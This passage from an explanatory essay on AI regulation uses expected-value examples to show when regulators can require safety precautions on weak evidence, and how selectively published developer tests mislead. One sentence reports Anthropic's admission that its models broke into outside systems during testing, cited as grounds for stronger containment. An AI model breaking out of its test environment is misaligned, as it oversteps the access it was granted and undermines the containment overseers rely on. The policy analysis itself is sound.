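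Open models are easier to test independently, but an evaluator who downloads one can't see the developer's training records or internal incidents. A government may get both for a closed model, but only if the company agrees or the law requires it. Most countries have neither a testing institute nor a major developer. The UN panel noted that even many advanced economies lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, so their regulators depend on system cards and on other countries' tests.

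### Deciding before the evidence is good

Unlike a reviewer, who can stop after rating the evidence as very low certainty, a regulator still has to decide what to do, because doing nothing is also a decision. The UN panel warned that by the time the evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it.

How good the evidence needs to be depends on the costs of being wrong. Suppose that a model has a probability p of being unsafe, and that an unsafe model would cause $1 billion of damage. A filter would cost $10 million and have a 50% chance of preventing the damage. Requiring the filter makes sense if

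p × 0.5 × 1,000 > 10,

which means that p must be above 2%. If the regulator's best estimate is 5%, the filter is worth requiring even though a reviewer would rate the evidence behind that estimate as low. More research might move the estimate to 3% or 10%, but neither would change the decision.

Now suppose the developer publishes a reassuring test result. If the developer ran only that test and would have published any result, it might favour safety by 3 to 1, as in the earlier example. The probability that the model is unsafe would then fall from 5% to about 1.7%, and the filter would no longer be worth its cost. If the developer ran five independent tests and published one good result, that result would favour safety by only 1.2 to 1. The probability would fall to about 4.2%, and the regulator should still require the filter. Here, knowing how many tests the developer ran would help the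 regulator more than having a more precise score.

Weak evidence can justify adding a low-burden precaution more easily than removing one. Anthropic's admission that its models broke into outside systems during tests is a good enough reason to require better containment, even though nobody outside the company can check how often this happens. Showing that containment was unnecessary would require much stronger evidence.

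The same reasoning counts against drastic measures. If the precaution cost $200 million instead of $10 million, p would have to exceed 40%. In June 2026, a Commerce Department directive forced Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models worldwide, and the government reversed it after 18 days. Tucker and colleagues called this kind of intervention reckless and objected that it relied on executive discretion instead of a process set out in law. An emergency can justify acting before a full review, but a suspension imposes large costs on people who have done nothing wrong, so the government should at least explain what evidence it relied on.

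Regulators can limit the harm from a wrong decision by publishing their reasons, setting an expiry date and specifying what evidence would change their minds. For example, a regulator that accepted METR's view of the August report should reconsider as soon as Anthropic has a substantially more capable model, even if only its staff can use it.
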